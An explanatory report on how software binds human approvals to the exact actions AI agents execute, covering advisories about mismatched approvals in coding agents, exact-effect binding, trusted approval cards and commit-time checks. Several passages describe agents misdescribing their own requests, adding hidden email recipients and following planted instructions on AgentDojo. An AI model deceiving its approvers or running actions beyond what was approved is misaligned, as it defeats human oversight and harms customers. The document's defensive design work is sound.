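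Software should recheck the facts behind an approval often, but ask for a new approval only when one of those facts has changed. After a supervisor approves a refund, for example, the software can reread the few facts her decision depends on, such as the balance and any earlier refunds. If they are the same, it issues the refund without asking her again. If the balance has dropped to zero, it shows her the change and asks again. A new phone number on the account should not trigger another request. Someone therefore has to list the relevant facts in advance, and a relevant fact left off the list can change without anyone noticing.

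Even this recheck happens slightly before the payment, so a colleague could issue a refund in between. To prevent that, the component that finalizes the payment has to check the premises in the same atomic step.

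## Does the approval cover the action that actually runs?

Suppose nothing about the customer's account changes while her refund waits for approval. The supervisor sees "Refund $400 to the customer" on the screen and approves it. The request also specifies which card will receive the money, but the screen doesn't show that field, and the agent has filled in another customer's card. The $400 goes to the wrong person. Rereading the account just before paying would not have caught the error, because the company did owe the customer $400.

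An approval can go out of date only if something changes during the wait. Nothing changed here, so a faster supervisor would have made the same mistake. To prevent it, the approval has to cover the whole action, and the software has to run only that action. Limiting an approval to one operation, target and set of arguments is called exact-effect binding.

### Seventeen fixed flaws

Santos-Grueiro collected 17 advisories (public notices of security flaws) from Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. To be included, each had to name a patched version, an approval or standing rule, and a lasting effect that the approval or rule did not allow. In five, a fact changed after the approval. In the other 12, nothing changed, but the software ran something the approval had never covered. The vendors' labels fit this split. They filed four of the five under the standard category for time-of-check to time-of-use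 (TOCTOU) flaws, and none of the 12.

| What differed | Advisories | Example | What the fixes do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments | 4 | The same program ran with other arguments | Show, record or compare all the arguments |
| Program | 2 | A different program ran from the one on the screen | Compare the exact command, or record the program inside a wrapper |
| Directory | 2 | A command approved for one folder ran in another | Tie the approval to the folder |
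| Machine | 2 | A file transfer approved for one machine ran on another | Tie the approval to the machine |
| Environment | 1 | A request ran with changed settings | Include the settings in the approval |
| Version | 1 | A plugin approved at a fixed version came from a branch with the same name | Compare the version's identifier |

Six of these 12 fixes show the person more or record more in the grant, and the other six add a comparison at execution. A product needs both kinds, because a complete record doesn't help unless something checks the action against it, and that check can only cover what was recorded.

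GitLab's *GHSA-hwpq-rrpf-pgcq* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of flaws, describes one of the program mismatches. OpenClaw tidied up a command's text for display and used that text to identify the approved command, but ran the original. *GHSA-hjvp-qhm6-wrh2* (2026), an entry in OSV, a database of flaws in open-source software, describes the environment case, in which someone could reuse an approved request with different settings. OSV lists that flaw as low severity and limited to uncommon setups.

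The fixes for the other five advisories mostly recheck a fact the approval relied on. For example, OpenClaw now compares a script with a snapshot taken at approval, and Cursor prompts for approval again if someone edits an approved configuration entry.

Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, possibly because it had more of these flaws, or because more people were looking for them and its developers published what they found. Santos-Grueiro does not estimate a general failure rate from the collection, which shows only that such mismatches occur in released products and take several forms.

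### Binding the $400 refund

Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, built a gateway called ASU that binds approvals to exact effects. It runs on a separate machine, and the agent's tool calls have to pass through it. A gateway of this kind would handle the refund as follows:

1. It rewrites the request in a canonical form, so that the same action always produces the same text. "$400" and "400.00 USD" both become 40,000 cents, and the fields go into a fixed order.
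2. It shows the supervisor that form, including the destination card.
3. When she approves, it records a digest of the form. A digest is a short code computed from data, and changing even one character of the data produces a different code.
4. When the agent asks for the refund to go ahead, the gateway computes the digest of whatever the agent has submitted. If the two digests match, the gateway runs its own stored copy of the request. Otherwise it runs nothing.

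The digests in this table are invented and shortened. The supervisor has approved a $400 refund to the customer's original card, with digest 8d2c.

| What the agent submits | Digest | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The same refund, with the amount written "400" | 8d2c | The gateway pays |
| A refund of $4,000 | f417 | The gateway refuses |
| $400 to another card | 51be | The gateway refuses |
| The approved refund a second time | 8d2c | The digest matches, so something else has to stop it |

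The last row shows that a digest alone doesn't satisfy clause B3 of the approval contract, which requires an approved effect to happen at most once. ASU therefore marks each approval as used in the same step that releases the action.

Binding covers only the facts stated in the request, such as the amount and target. Santos-Grueiro treats facts outside the request, such as a file's content, as premises, which need their own check.

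In ASU the supervisor's phone signs the digest, so anyone with her public key can later confirm what her phone signed. Kodathala and colleagues found no such record in any of the ten agent frameworks and toolkits they audited. In their simulated trials, changing the arguments after approval succeeded every time when the approval covered only a run or session, and never against ASU.

Banks already follow this principle. Kodathala and colleagues describe EU rules on strong customer authentication that require the code approving a remote payment to be linked to a specific amount and payee. The payer must see both, and changing either one voids the code.

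Showing only the payee and amount may be enough for a bank transfer, but it leaves out most of an email. The researchers tested this on AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which planted text is meant to divert an agent from its task. A simulated approver let through 20% of the unwanted actions when shown only those two fields, compared with 6% when shown the full request. The difference came from emails with extra recipients or contents that the shorter display left out.

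The canonical form also has to match what the software will run. In a later OpenClaw flaw, described in OSV's *GHSA-98ch-45wp-ch47*, the approval left out some environment settings that the software still applied at execution. The fix was to make both steps process the settings the same way. A mismatch can also err on the safe side by causing valid approvals to be rejected. Microsoft's toolkit for governing agents writes decimal numbers in its own format, so a checker written in another programming language would compute a different digest for three of the five decimals that Kodathala and colleagues tried.

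### Who writes the text on the screen

Binding an approval to an action doesn't help a supervisor who approves the wrong action because the screen misdescribes it. According to *What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026), coding agents write their own approval prompts, so the person approves the agent's summary of the action. The model may have misunderstood the action or left out an important detail. It could also describe the action falsely if it is following instructions hidden in something it has read.

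Weng calls the missing property consent integrity. It requires a trusted program outside the agent to build the display from the real request and include the facts that matter for security, such as where data will go or whether a deletion is permanent. The display must reach the person over a channel that the agent can't write to or answer on, and the approval must allow only the displayed action. The idea comes from digital signatures, where engineers call it "what you see is what you sign". *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) applies it to browser agents, with an approval card built from the web action that will run.

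Kodathala and colleagues measured how much a trusted display helps, using 15 language models as approvers, a role that models already fill in some products. In one case, the user had asked the agent to email a report to the user's boss, and the agent's request added a hidden copy to a stranger. All 15 models approved the email when they saw the agent's description, which didn't mention the copy, and all 15 refused it when they saw a card that the gateway had built from the request.

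Across 23 such requests, the models refused 30% when they read the agent's description and 98% when they read the card. They also refused 16% of harmless requests when they read the card, and none when they read the description. Most of the harmless requests were refused because the test materials had placeholder text where a real email would have had a message. Without those refusals, the 16% would have been about 2%.

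Including the agent's own explanation on the trusted card can undo the card's benefit. On AgentDojo, with the agent lying about its request, unwanted actions succeeded 54% of the time when a simulated approver read only the agent's account. With the trusted card, the rate was 3% for an approver who compared the card with the task, but still 54% for one who believed the agent's explanation at the bottom of the card. Removing the explanation lowered that approver's rate to 5%. The 15 language models decided almost identically with and without the explanation. No people took part, so nobody knows which of these approvers a busy supervisor would resemble. Until then, leaving the explanation off the card looks safer.

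A trusted display can still be incomplete. GitLab reports another OpenClaw flaw, in which the approval screen cut off very long commands even though the whole command would run. ASU's card also shortens long values, but it marks the cut and lets the reader expand the text. It shows invisible characters, lists every recipient in the title and puts the agent's explanation in a closed box labelled as untrusted.

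Showing the card on a separate phone made no measurable difference compared with a trusted display on the agent's own computer. But the experiments never let the agent tamper with that computer's screen, which is the danger a phone would guard against. The phone also doesn't display the action a digest stands for when it signs the digest, so the supervisor has to trust that the page on her phone shows the right action.

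### Consequences that the request doesn't show

A supervisor who sees the complete, accurate request may still not know what will happen. For example, "close account 1187" doesn't show that closing an account also triggers a refund, an email and a deletion.

*Agent Approval Laundering* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compared 111 approval records from coding agents with what the approved commands had done, using six broad kinds of effect, such as writing files or contacting a network. In one case, an agent asked for approval to install a software project's packages. The approval record named the install command correctly, but the installation also ran a follow-up script and wrote a file.

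| Information used | Records that missed at least one kind of effect |
|---|---|
| What the approval record states | 40 of 111 |
| Plus general knowledge of what such commands do | 17 of 111 |
| Plus the project's configuration files | 13 of 111 |

Most of the gap is therefore avoidable, because someone could have worked out the missing effects before the approval. Predicting effects in advance does produce some false warnings. For instance, a prediction based on general knowledge about install commands was wrong that the installation above would use the network.

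Zhang and colleagues also prove that no rule that uses only the record can close the gap. Suppose two installations have identical records, but one writes a file that the company's policy forbids. The rule has to treat them alike, so it will get one of them wrong. They address this by predicting the effects from the project's files and attaching the prediction to the request before the person decides. On 17 new workflows, this cut the number of effects missing from the records from ten to three. The categories are coarse, so a supervisor who sees "writes files" can't tell which files.

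Weng takes a different approach and treats anything the software can't interpret as a reason to ask. The prototype reads a command, follows it into any script it calls, and marks the action "uninspectable" if it still can't tell what will happen. Weng tested it on two public collections:

| Test | Commands | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Documented misuses of ordinary programs | 1,330 | 10.0% passed with no warning |
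| Examples of normal use | 28,798 | 87.0% marked uninspectable |

Every misuse that passed the checker used a program on the prototype's list of trusted tools. A shorter list would let fewer misuses through but would interrupt people even more often. Weng concludes that a checker that only reads commands from outside can't avoid this trade-off. At 87%, the warning would appear so often that people would probably stop reading it. The prototype also assumes, but doesn't enforce, that every action passes through the checker and that the agent can't reach the approval screen.

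A third option is to find out what the action would do before asking for approval. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* proposes doing a trial run of risky calls and tying the approval to the resulting effect. If the agent asks to delete every account that has been inactive for a year, the supervisor would see the accounts the request selects. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, similarly argues that approval of code changes, database commands and scripts should cover the effect as the receiving system will interpret it. This approach suits databases and files, where software can compute the change in advance. It is harder with a script that contacts an outside service, because a trial run might itself have side effects.

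When actions remain unpredictable, the company can limit what they can reach. A script that runs without network access or payment credentials can't send the $400 anywhere, whatever the supervisor understood when she approved it.

### What frameworks match an approval against

Kodathala and colleagues tested whether frameworks run the approved arguments or whatever arguments are present when the run resumes. Of the eight approval mechanisms they could test, three passed, one partly passed and four failed. Santos-Grueiro separately examined LangChain's ready-made approval component and OpenHands, an open-source coding agent.

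| Framework | How it connects a "yes" to an action |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | By the call's identifier and its arguments, so it rejects a resumed run whose arguments differ |
| AutoGen (code approval) | It runs exactly the code that the person approved |
| Model Context Protocol, Python kit | The server keeps the arguments, though the person's answer isn't tied to them |
| Google ADK | It rejected mismatched answers, but a program that can edit the stored session can change the arguments |
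| LangGraph and Agno | They run whatever arguments are in the saved state on resume |
| Pydantic AI | It runs the arguments in the message history that the calling program supplies |
| CrewAI (check before a tool call) | A later piece of code can change arguments that an earlier one approved |
| LangChain (approval component) | By the call's position in the list of pending calls |
| OpenHands | One confirmation releases every pending action |

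The audit did not cover Claude Code or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. According to Santos-Grueiro, Claude Code's documentation says that the product rechecks where a path leads when it opens a file. Codex's documentation doesn't state what a one-time approval covers.

The results describe each framework's default behaviour, which a developer can improve on. A company using LangGraph could let only its own trusted service write to the saved state and resume runs. It could also compute a digest when the supervisor approves and check it inside the refund tool. Either measure would catch an amount that changed from $400 to $4,000 while the run was paused.

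### How much may "always allow" cover?

A standing approval lets an agent repeat an action without asking again. Because the person gives it before the later requests exist, nobody can check those requests against an exact approved request, so the approval has to include explicit limits.

Many products offer "always allow" for a whole tool. In an example from *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026), a user clicks "always allow" to let an agent search a folder of sales documents, and the same permission later covers a search of the entire home directory.

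Santos-Grueiro's test for a standing approval is whether the software can determine, for each new action, that the recorded limits cover the action's full input. Several of the 12 mismatches were reusable approvals that had recorded too little, such as the program but not its arguments or the machine it ran on. The software must also enforce the limits it records. GitLab's *CVE-2026-53853* (2026) describes an OpenClaw setting that let operators restrict a permitted program to certain arguments. On Linux and macOS, OpenClaw checked only the program, so these rules also allowed it to run with other arguments.

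Li and colleagues' alternative, ConLeash, lets the user choose limits such as "this file" or "this folder". It describes each call by where its input comes from, where its output goes, how sensitive the data are and what kind of effect it has. Calls within the chosen limits run without a prompt, and any other call prompts the user again. On a benchmark of 984 recorded sequences of tool calls, ConLeash let 98.3% of harmless calls through and caught 99.4% of those that exceeded the limits. On 50 real agent sessions, it caught 95.5%.

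In a 16-person study, participants chose "always allow" 3.5 times as often when it came with limits as when it covered a whole tool, and 15 preferred ConLeash. This suggests that people will use narrower permissions, but the study was small, and a preference doesn't show that people choose sensible limits.

ASU's standing approvals are stricter. They fix every argument, including recipients, accounts and file paths, except an amount, which gets a maximum, and free text, which gets a maximum length. Each approval applies to one tool in one session, expires, and has a cap on the number of uses and the total amount. In Kodathala and colleagues' simulations, offering standing approvals reduced the share of attempts to switch to a new recipient that a careful approver let through from 20% to zero. For a careless approver, the share rose from 30% to 70%, because a careless "yes" also covered later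 uses.

A company might want to let its agent make refunds under $50 without asking. ASU's standing approvals couldn't express that rule, because every customer is a new recipient. The company could instead require that the money go back to the card that made the original purchase, and have the payment service look up that card so the agent never supplies it. The rule would also need a limit on total refunds, because a hundred refunds of $49 come to $4,900. ASU's default policy requires a new approval after five actions or $200 within ten minutes, even if a standing approval covers each action.

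## What has to be checked at the moment the effect becomes final?

By the time the payment service is ready to refund the $400, the approval may be out of date or may cover a different action. Each fault has its own fix, such as rereading the account or comparing digests. Santos-Grueiro combines these fixes in one rule, commit-time authorization, which lets an effect commit only if a single complete, current justification covers it. The rule applies at the sink, the component that makes an effect durable, such as a database, a mail server or a code repository.

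A justification has up to five parts.

| Part | What must hold at the commit point | In the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | An approval is still in force | The supervisor has not withdrawn her "yes" |
| Premises | The outside facts behind the approval still hold | The company still owes the customer $400 |
| Dependencies | Every step that had to come first has finished | The check for open disputes is complete |
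| Binding | The justification names exactly this effect | The customer, amount and card all match |
| Eligible path | The run that requested the effect may still act | Nobody has cancelled the account closure |

A company's policy lists the parts each kind of action needs. Every policy must require a grant and a binding, but whether it requires the other three parts depends on the action.

Let J be one bundle of evidence, and let G, P, D, B and E stand for the five parts in the table. In simplified notation, for a given effect and the state of the world at the commit point,

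Valid(J) = G(J) ∧ P(J) ∧ D(J) ∧ B(J) ∧ E(J)

where ∧ means "and". The effect may commit if Valid(J) is true for at least one bundle J. In words, at least one bundle must pass every test by itself, at the instant of the commit. A second bundle that has gone stale does no harm, as long as the first one is complete.

The agent cannot write this evidence itself. Each part is a claim signed by the component responsible for that fact, so the approval service signs the claim about the approval and the ticket system signs the claim about the ticket's version.

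### Why the parts have to belong together

Santos-Grueiro shows with a small example that it isn't enough to check that some approval is in force and that some evidence matches the current facts. The details about the dispute are added here for illustration.

1. A supervisor reads a ticket asking for an account closure, which is at version 7, and gives approval 3.
2. The customer adds a note, and the ticket moves to version 8. Nobody withdraws approval 3.
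3. A second supervisor reads version 8 and gives approval 4.
4. She then realises that the note mentions a payment dispute, and withdraws approval 4.

| Approval | Still in force? | Given for the current version? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Yes | No, it was given for version 7 |
| 4 | No, the supervisor withdrew it | Yes |

Software that checks each fact separately finds an approval in force (number 3) and evidence for the current version (from number 4). It then closes the account, which neither supervisor wants, even though no approval in force covers the current version of the ticket.

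The correct rule requires G(J) and P(J) to be true for the same J. The faulty check allows G(J) to be true for one J and P(J) for another. Santos-Grueiro proved that the faulty check can accept an unauthorized effect even when every claim in the mixture is genuine, so better signatures alone would not prevent the error.

The fix is to put the bundle's identifier in each signed claim and reject any bundle whose claims have different identifiers. If approval 4 were still in force, the closure could proceed on the evidence for approval 4 alone.

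This failure, called pooling, has so far appeared only in constructed cases, but a similar one is well known in large permission systems. *Zanzibar*, by Pang, Caceres and colleagues, describes the system that stores and checks access permissions across Google's services. AuthZed, which sells permissions software, quotes the paper's account of the "new enemy" problem, in which a system applies old permissions to new content. In AuthZed's example, an office removes its interns' access before a staff party, but the door codes update only at midnight, so an intern can still get in. As in pooling, the permission and the content are each genuine but come from different times.

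### Why a last-second check still fails

The company can't make a payment safe by having its software reread everything just before it calls the payment service. *How to do distributed locking* (Kleppmann, 2016) explains why, using the example of a program that may change a shared file only while it holds a lock that expires after a set time. The program checks that its lock is valid, then pauses before writing. When it resumes, the lock has expired, but it writes anyway because it has already done its check.

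Routine memory clean-up can cause such a freeze and has occasionally stopped programs for minutes. A network delay can cause the same fault without a freeze. In one incident at GitHub, the network delayed messages by about 90 seconds.

Kleppmann's remedy moves the check to the storage service. Each new holder of the lock gets a higher number and sends it with every write. If the service has already accepted a write numbered 34, it rejects a late one numbered 33, whether or not the sender has detected that it lost the lock.

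A refund requires checking more than a number, but the principle is the same. In one atomic step, the sink locks the records the refund depends on, checks the justification, records the refund and releases the lock. If a colleague's manual refund is recorded first, the check fails because the company no longer owes anything, and the sink rejects the agent's refund. If the agent's refund is recorded first, the sink rejects the colleague's, provided that hers also has to pass through the sink.

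The service that receives the write has to support such a step. *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026) states the same requirement for a system that tracks a user's changing instructions.

Santos-Grueiro built CommitGate, a program that checks the evidence early and then has the sink check it again as part of the write. The tests used three small services, which held a web page, a ticket and the output of a delegated worker. Each service ran four cases in which the effect was authorized and four in which it was not. The table shows how many unauthorized effects committed, out of three for each kind of fault.

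| Fault | No check | Recheck before the write | Atomic check at the sink | CommitGate and atomic sink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The evidence is already invalid | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Something changes after the last check | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| A claim is forged | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| A required claim is missing | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| All 12 | 12 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

All four designs let every authorized effect through, so the atomic designs did not do better by refusing everything. The recheck in this test covered only the record about to change. A more thorough recheck would have done better on three of the rows, but would still have missed every change made after it ran.

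The last two columns are identical, so the atomic sink provides the safety. When a sink can check the whole justification itself, CommitGate only refuses bad requests early and reports which piece of evidence is missing. CommitGate becomes necessary when the sink can check only part of the justification. In a test with the code-storage system Git, for example, the sink checked the approval and the old version of the code in one step, but CommitGate had to verify the signatures and the binding.

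Software that already groups actions into transactions also needs the check. Atomix, which Mohammadi and colleagues built to manage agents' side effects, determines when an effect is ready for release, but the application must check whether it is still allowed. In Santos-Grueiro's test, Atomix with checks on the record alone released ten publications, six of them without a valid approval. With CommitGate and an atomic sink added, it released only the four with valid approvals.

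### LangChain's approval step, with and without the check

When the model requests a write, LangChain's ready-made approval component shows a person the current state. It accepts the person's answer later and runs the write without rechecking the state. Santos-Grueiro connected the unmodified component to a ticket service, first on its own and then with CommitGate and an atomic sink.

In 12 scripted cases, LangChain alone applied all 14 writes. Eight were unauthorized, for reasons such as a withdrawn approval, a changed ticket or a tool that nobody had approved. With the added checks, none of those eight took effect, and every write with a current, exact approval still went through. These included a call that the reviewer had edited before approving and a write that relied on a second person's approval after the first person had withdrawn theirs.

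Language models then chose the tools themselves. Across 120 runs with five models, the protected system handled 131 attempted writes, applying all 62 that had a current, exact approval and refusing the other 69. In a smaller comparison, the facts behind 28 writes changed just as the writes came up for approval. LangChain without the protection applied all 28, and the protected version refused them all.

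These results show that the checks enforce the stated policy through a real framework's approval step, and that the integration takes only 187 lines of code. They don't show how often approvals go stale in ordinary use, because the test scripts made the changes happen at the worst time. They also can't show that the policy was good. In one case, all five models requested two writes together, and the approver accepted both while the ticket was at version 7. The first write moved the ticket to version 8, so the protected system refused the second, which would probably have surprised a supervisor who had approved both.

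### Single-use reservations

One atomic step can check the approval and issue the refund only if the same system handles both. Often one service records approvals and another holds the resource. The second service can then lock its own records, but it cannot stop a supervisor from withdrawing her approval in the first.

Santos-Grueiro tested this with separate approval and ticket services. One design used a version condition, a standard feature of web requests that makes a service write only if the record is still at a specified version.

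| What happened | No check | Version condition | Reread both services first | Single-use reservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | Applied | Applied | Applied | Applied |
| The approval lapsed, but the ticket stayed the same | Applied wrongly | Applied wrongly | Refused | Refused |
| The approval lapsed after the last check | Applied wrongly | Applied wrongly | Applied wrongly | Refused |
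| One approval lapsed, but another was still valid | Applied | Applied | Applied | Applied |

In 300 runs with five models, every repetition of a case gave the same outcome. The models only copied a prepared action before anything changed, so the repetitions added little to what one run of each case would have shown.

The version condition fails here even though it is atomic, because the ticket's version doesn't record whether the approval is still in force. A reservation closes that gap. For a refund, it would work as follows:

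1. After the supervisor has approved, the software asks the approval service for a reservation.
2. The approval service checks that her approval is in force. It issues a reservation that names the exact refund, the version of the account record, an expiry time and a number that will work only once.
3. The sink checks the reservation against its own records. In a single step, it makes the refund and marks the number as used.

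The reservation is needed only during execution, so it can last just seconds even if the request waited all night for an answer. If it lasts τ seconds and each service's clock is within ε seconds of the correct time, the refund happens at most τ + 2ε seconds after the approval service issued the reservation. With a ten-second reservation and clocks accurate to five milliseconds, the limit is 10.01 seconds.

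During those seconds the supervisor can't withdraw her approval. If the approval service issues the reservation at 10:20:00 and she changes her mind at 10:20:04, the refund can still go through until 10:20:10. A shorter reservation lifetime reduces this period. To eliminate it, the approval service must be able to recall reservations, or the two services must commit together. Santos-Grueiro tested withdrawing approval during a reservation's lifetime only in simulated time.

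Another difficulty is that many sinks belong to outside companies, such as payment or mail providers, that are unlikely to read a customer's internal reservations. *AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) is designed for outside services that can recognise a repeated request. It commits the approval when the customer's own database records that the request is being submitted. Withdrawing the approval stops the request only if it happens before that record is made.

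Tong and colleagues also address the case where a reply is lost and the company can't tell whether the provider has acted. Their system keeps the approval reserved and doesn't issue a replacement until it has proof that nothing happened and has blocked the original request from taking effect late. Tests on Stripe's payment service included 30 races between confirming and cancelling a payment and ten recoveries from crashes, and none produced a duplicate. If a provider can neither commit atomically nor recognise repeated requests, the system doesn't retry automatically, so an uncertain payment stays uncertain until someone resolves it.

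### Sixteen writers and one success

CommitGate adds little delay. It took 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds longer to admit an effect than a simpler program that applied the same rule. The whole path, including the reservation, typically took 47 to 57 milliseconds. Santos-Grueiro did not time a write without a reservation, so the first figure measures the delay from CommitGate's form of evidence, not from reservations. Both figures are negligible compared with a twenty-minute wait for a supervisor.

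A larger problem arises when several agents try to change the same record. In one test, 16 programs tried to write to one record at the same time, each with its own valid reservation. Only one succeeded, because its write changed the record's version and the other 15 reservations still named the old one. The simpler program did no better, and longer reservations didn't help because they still named the old version. When the 16 programs wrote to different records, nearly all succeeded with reservations of one second or more.

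The 15 refusals are correct because each of those approvals was for a version of the record that no longer existed. But if a person had to approve every retry, and all the refused writes were retried together each round, 16 writes would take 16 + 15 + … + 1 = 136 approvals.

A company can avoid most of this by tying each approval to the relevant facts instead of the whole record. In a separate test with nine harmless changes, such as withdrawing an approval for another action, claims limited to those facts let all nine effects through, while a counter covering the whole service blocked them all.

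### What the proofs assume

Santos-Grueiro proved the rule's main properties in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. The central theorem is that every effect the sink commits has a complete, valid justification at the instant of the commit, even if other people withdraw approvals, change records or cancel runs between any two of the sink's steps.

The theorem depends on several conditions:

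- No write bypasses the sink.
- The sink checks and writes in one indivisible step.
- The policy asks for everything that matters.
- Nobody can forge a claim, and the components that issue claims do so honestly and never reuse an identifier.

The reservation theorem also needs the limit on clock error. Other theorems show what happens when a condition fails. For instance, an incomplete policy permits a forbidden effect even when the sink is atomic.

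The proofs cover a mathematical model, but not the Python programs used in the tests, recovery after a crash, or a change of policy while a request is waiting. Full protection against pooling requires the premise to be the version that the approver saw, and the two-service prototypes do not meet this condition. In the test with separate approval and ticket services, the software recorded the version that the agent saw, and the tests made sure that the two versions were the same.

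The rule also doesn't limit an approval to one use. A reservation works only once, but the supervisor's original approval could justify a second $400 refund unless the policy says that a refund uses up the approval. A company that wants the at-most-once guarantee of clause B3 has to include that rule in its policy.

### Keeping the approval in a ledger

A design called guarded commit puts more weight on how the approval came about. It treats the person's decision as part of the workflow's own state, stored in a ledger together with the evidence that the person saw. Before an irreversible action, a component called the commit adapter checks four conditions:

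1. The path that the run actually took passed through the right kind of approval step.
2. The decision rests on an identified version of the policy and an identified portion of the ledger.
3. The thing about to take effect is the thing that the person reviewed.
4. If the approval came from an earlier decision or an automatic rule, the ledger shows which one, and it was valid to use it.

The first condition catches a mistake that commit-time authorization would leave to the policy, such as an agent reaching the refund by a route without a review step. But none of the four conditions requires the software to reread the customer's balance. If a colleague has already refunded her manually, a guarded commit could let the second refund through even though the record of who approved it is complete and correct.

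The fourth condition allows software to reuse an old answer when exactly the same case comes up again. This was tested by replaying 271,035 public records of human decisions.

| Decisions replayed | Records | Reviews avoided by reuse | Decisions that differed from the person's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code changes written by agents | 33,056 | 0.9% | 0.04% |
| Machine translations | 236,532 | 16.8% | 5.3% |
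| Writing suggestions | 1,447 | 72.0% | 27.6% |

The last column is a share of all decisions. For writing suggestions, the reused answer was wrong in about 38% of the cases where it replaced a review. Code changes rarely repeat exactly, so reusing answers was fairly safe but saved almost no reviews. An automatic rule for "low-risk" translations did worse, since people had decided differently in about 63% of the extra cases it skipped. Identical requests can evidently deserve different answers, which is a reason not to reuse approvals for refunds.

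The replay supports only the conclusion that the records hold enough to reconstruct what people decided and what they were deciding on. No agent was running, nothing was at stake, and the records contained no proof of the reviewers' credentials. The path check also correctly sorted 999 artificial workflow plans, but the researchers had created the faults themselves.

### Who holds the key

Guarded commit depends on credential confinement, which would have stopped the PocketOS deletion. If the agent can use the payment key directly, it can bypass the adapter and make a payment that the ledger won't record.

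A company can confine a key in several ways. For each approved action, it can create a short-lived key that works only for that action and give it only to the adapter. It can block the agent's direct network access, as Khan did when testing SoundGate. It can also run the agent's tools in a sandbox, a restricted environment that contains no keys. A company with old keys in forgotten files will probably need more than one of these methods.

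Confinement depends on how well the company knows which credentials, addresses and processes could produce a protected effect. Tong and colleagues require a full inventory of them. Their prototype checks the running system against that inventory, but it can't discover a route that the inventory leaves out.

### Other versions of the rule

Several other designs from 2026 require similar evidence at the commit point. *CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) focuses on requests that pass through several components. Suppose the supervisor approves a payment to "merchant 9", and a faulty component translates that name into the wrong bank account before the final permit is issued. The permit then matches the payment, but both name the wrong account. *CONTINUITY* therefore requires separate evidence for each such translation.

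CONTINUITY and CommitGate have different gaps. Santos-Grueiro ran CONTINUITY on the ticket example and found that a permit for version 7 still worked after the ticket had moved to version 8. But CONTINUITY refuses a permit as soon as someone withdraws the approval behind it, whereas a CommitGate reservation stays valid until it expires.

*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) sets a fixed limit on an agent's authority, which only a new grant from the user can raise, however well the agent has behaved. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) covers rules that depend on shared totals. If a team has $500 left and two agents each try to spend $400, checking each agent separately would approve both, so the budget check has to stay valid until the money is spent. Santos-Grueiro's earlier CXI system also requires authority for the decision to act at all, since a sentence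 in a customer's email may be the only reason a request exists, even when all its details are right.

In all these designs, the system decides about one effect at a time, which is not enough to satisfy clause B4, under which no effect may occur after the system has reported a stop. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) points out that the system must also account for every delegated task and message still in transit before it can certify that no further effect is possible.

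### Facts that nobody declared

Commit-time authorization protects only the facts declared in the policy. If a refund policy requires a live approval, the right card and an open account but doesn't mention earlier refunds, the sink will check those three facts correctly and still refund a customer who has already been refunded. The sink stops the effect when evidence for a declared fact is missing, but it neither stops the effect nor logs an error when the policy omits a relevant fact.

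BSC-R, the system Shu (2026) presents in *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents*, ties each permission to the exact action and to the state of the authorization behind it. In a simulated test where these changed between permission and execution, it blocked all 4,403 invalid actions and allowed all 5,899 valid ones. On the 2,560 attack cases that Zheng and Yang wrote for CONTINUITY, it blocked the kinds of invalid effect it was designed to represent, but let 25% of all the attacks take effect. Shu concludes that even a correct checker can't enforce what its description of the world leaves out.

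In the same test, Shu's reconstruction of CommitGuard, an earlier version of CommitGate, let 44.5% of the attacks through, and CONTINUITY let through none. Santos-Grueiro replies that the reconstruction used a different policy and sink, and that the attacks test requirements that commit-time authorization doesn't include. Both points are fair, and CONTINUITY had the advantage of being tested on its own authors' cases. But Santos-Grueiro in effect concedes the objection by attributing the failures to what the policy left out.

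Santos-Grueiro bases the main answer on the 17 security advisories about approvals in coding agents. In 14 of them, the vendor's fix checks whether the grant is current and broad enough or whether the executed request matches it, which every policy must require anyway. The other three fixes depend on a premise that someone would have had to declare: the contents of a script, the program that a short name leads to, and the folder that a link points to. By this count, a company that declared nothing beyond the minimum would have avoided most of the flaws.

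The count is less reassuring for refunds than for coding tools because the collection's entry rules favour mismatches between the request and the approval. A colleague's forgotten manual refund, for example, would never appear in a security advisory. The figure of 14 also holds only if "the exact effect" includes every input to the action, including its environment settings. Someone still has to write software that captures them all, and several of the 17 flaws existed because a vendor had left one out.

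A company can guard against some omissions by tying the approval to the version of the whole customer record, so that any change to the record cancels the approval, even one nobody thought to list. This also causes needless refusals. In the LangChain tests, approvals tied to the whole ticket led to 16 refused writes after a change to a field the agent had never read. The method also covers only facts in the customer record. If the colleague's manual refund is in the payment provider's system and nobody has copied it to the record, the version stays the same and the second $400 goes out.

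## Can effects be staged until approval arrives?

The supervisor gives one answer for the whole account closure, but the checks at the commit point test each effect separately. Even if every check works, the refund and the email could go out before an open dispute blocks the deletion, as in the saga example. To avoid this, the company can stage the effects, which means preparing all of them in full and holding them until it can release them together.

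### How two-phase commit works

Database engineers coordinate such groups of actions with two-phase commit, a protocol in which every system first confirms that it can act, and none acts before a joint decision. Gray and Lamport (2004), in *Consensus on Transaction Commit*, describe it for several participants, each responsible for part of the work, and one coordinator. In outline, it has four steps:

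1. The coordinator asks every participant to prepare.
2. Each participant votes. If it can do its part, it saves everything it will need to disk and votes "yes". Otherwise it votes "no".
3. The coordinator decides. If every vote is "yes", it records a decision to commit. If any vote is "no" or doesn't arrive in time, it records a decision to abort.
4. The coordinator sends out the decision, and the participants carry out their parts or discard them.

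A participant can back out at any time before it votes "yes". After that, it can neither back out nor go ahead by itself, and it must be able to do its part even if it crashes and restarts. According to the manual page *PREPARE TRANSACTION*, the PostgreSQL database stores the prepared work on disk so that it can very probably commit the work later, even after a crash.

If the coordinator fails after every participant has voted "yes", the participants don't know whether it had decided to commit or to abort. None of them can safely discard its part, because another may already have received the order to commit. They therefore have to wait until someone repairs the coordinator, a state known as blocking.

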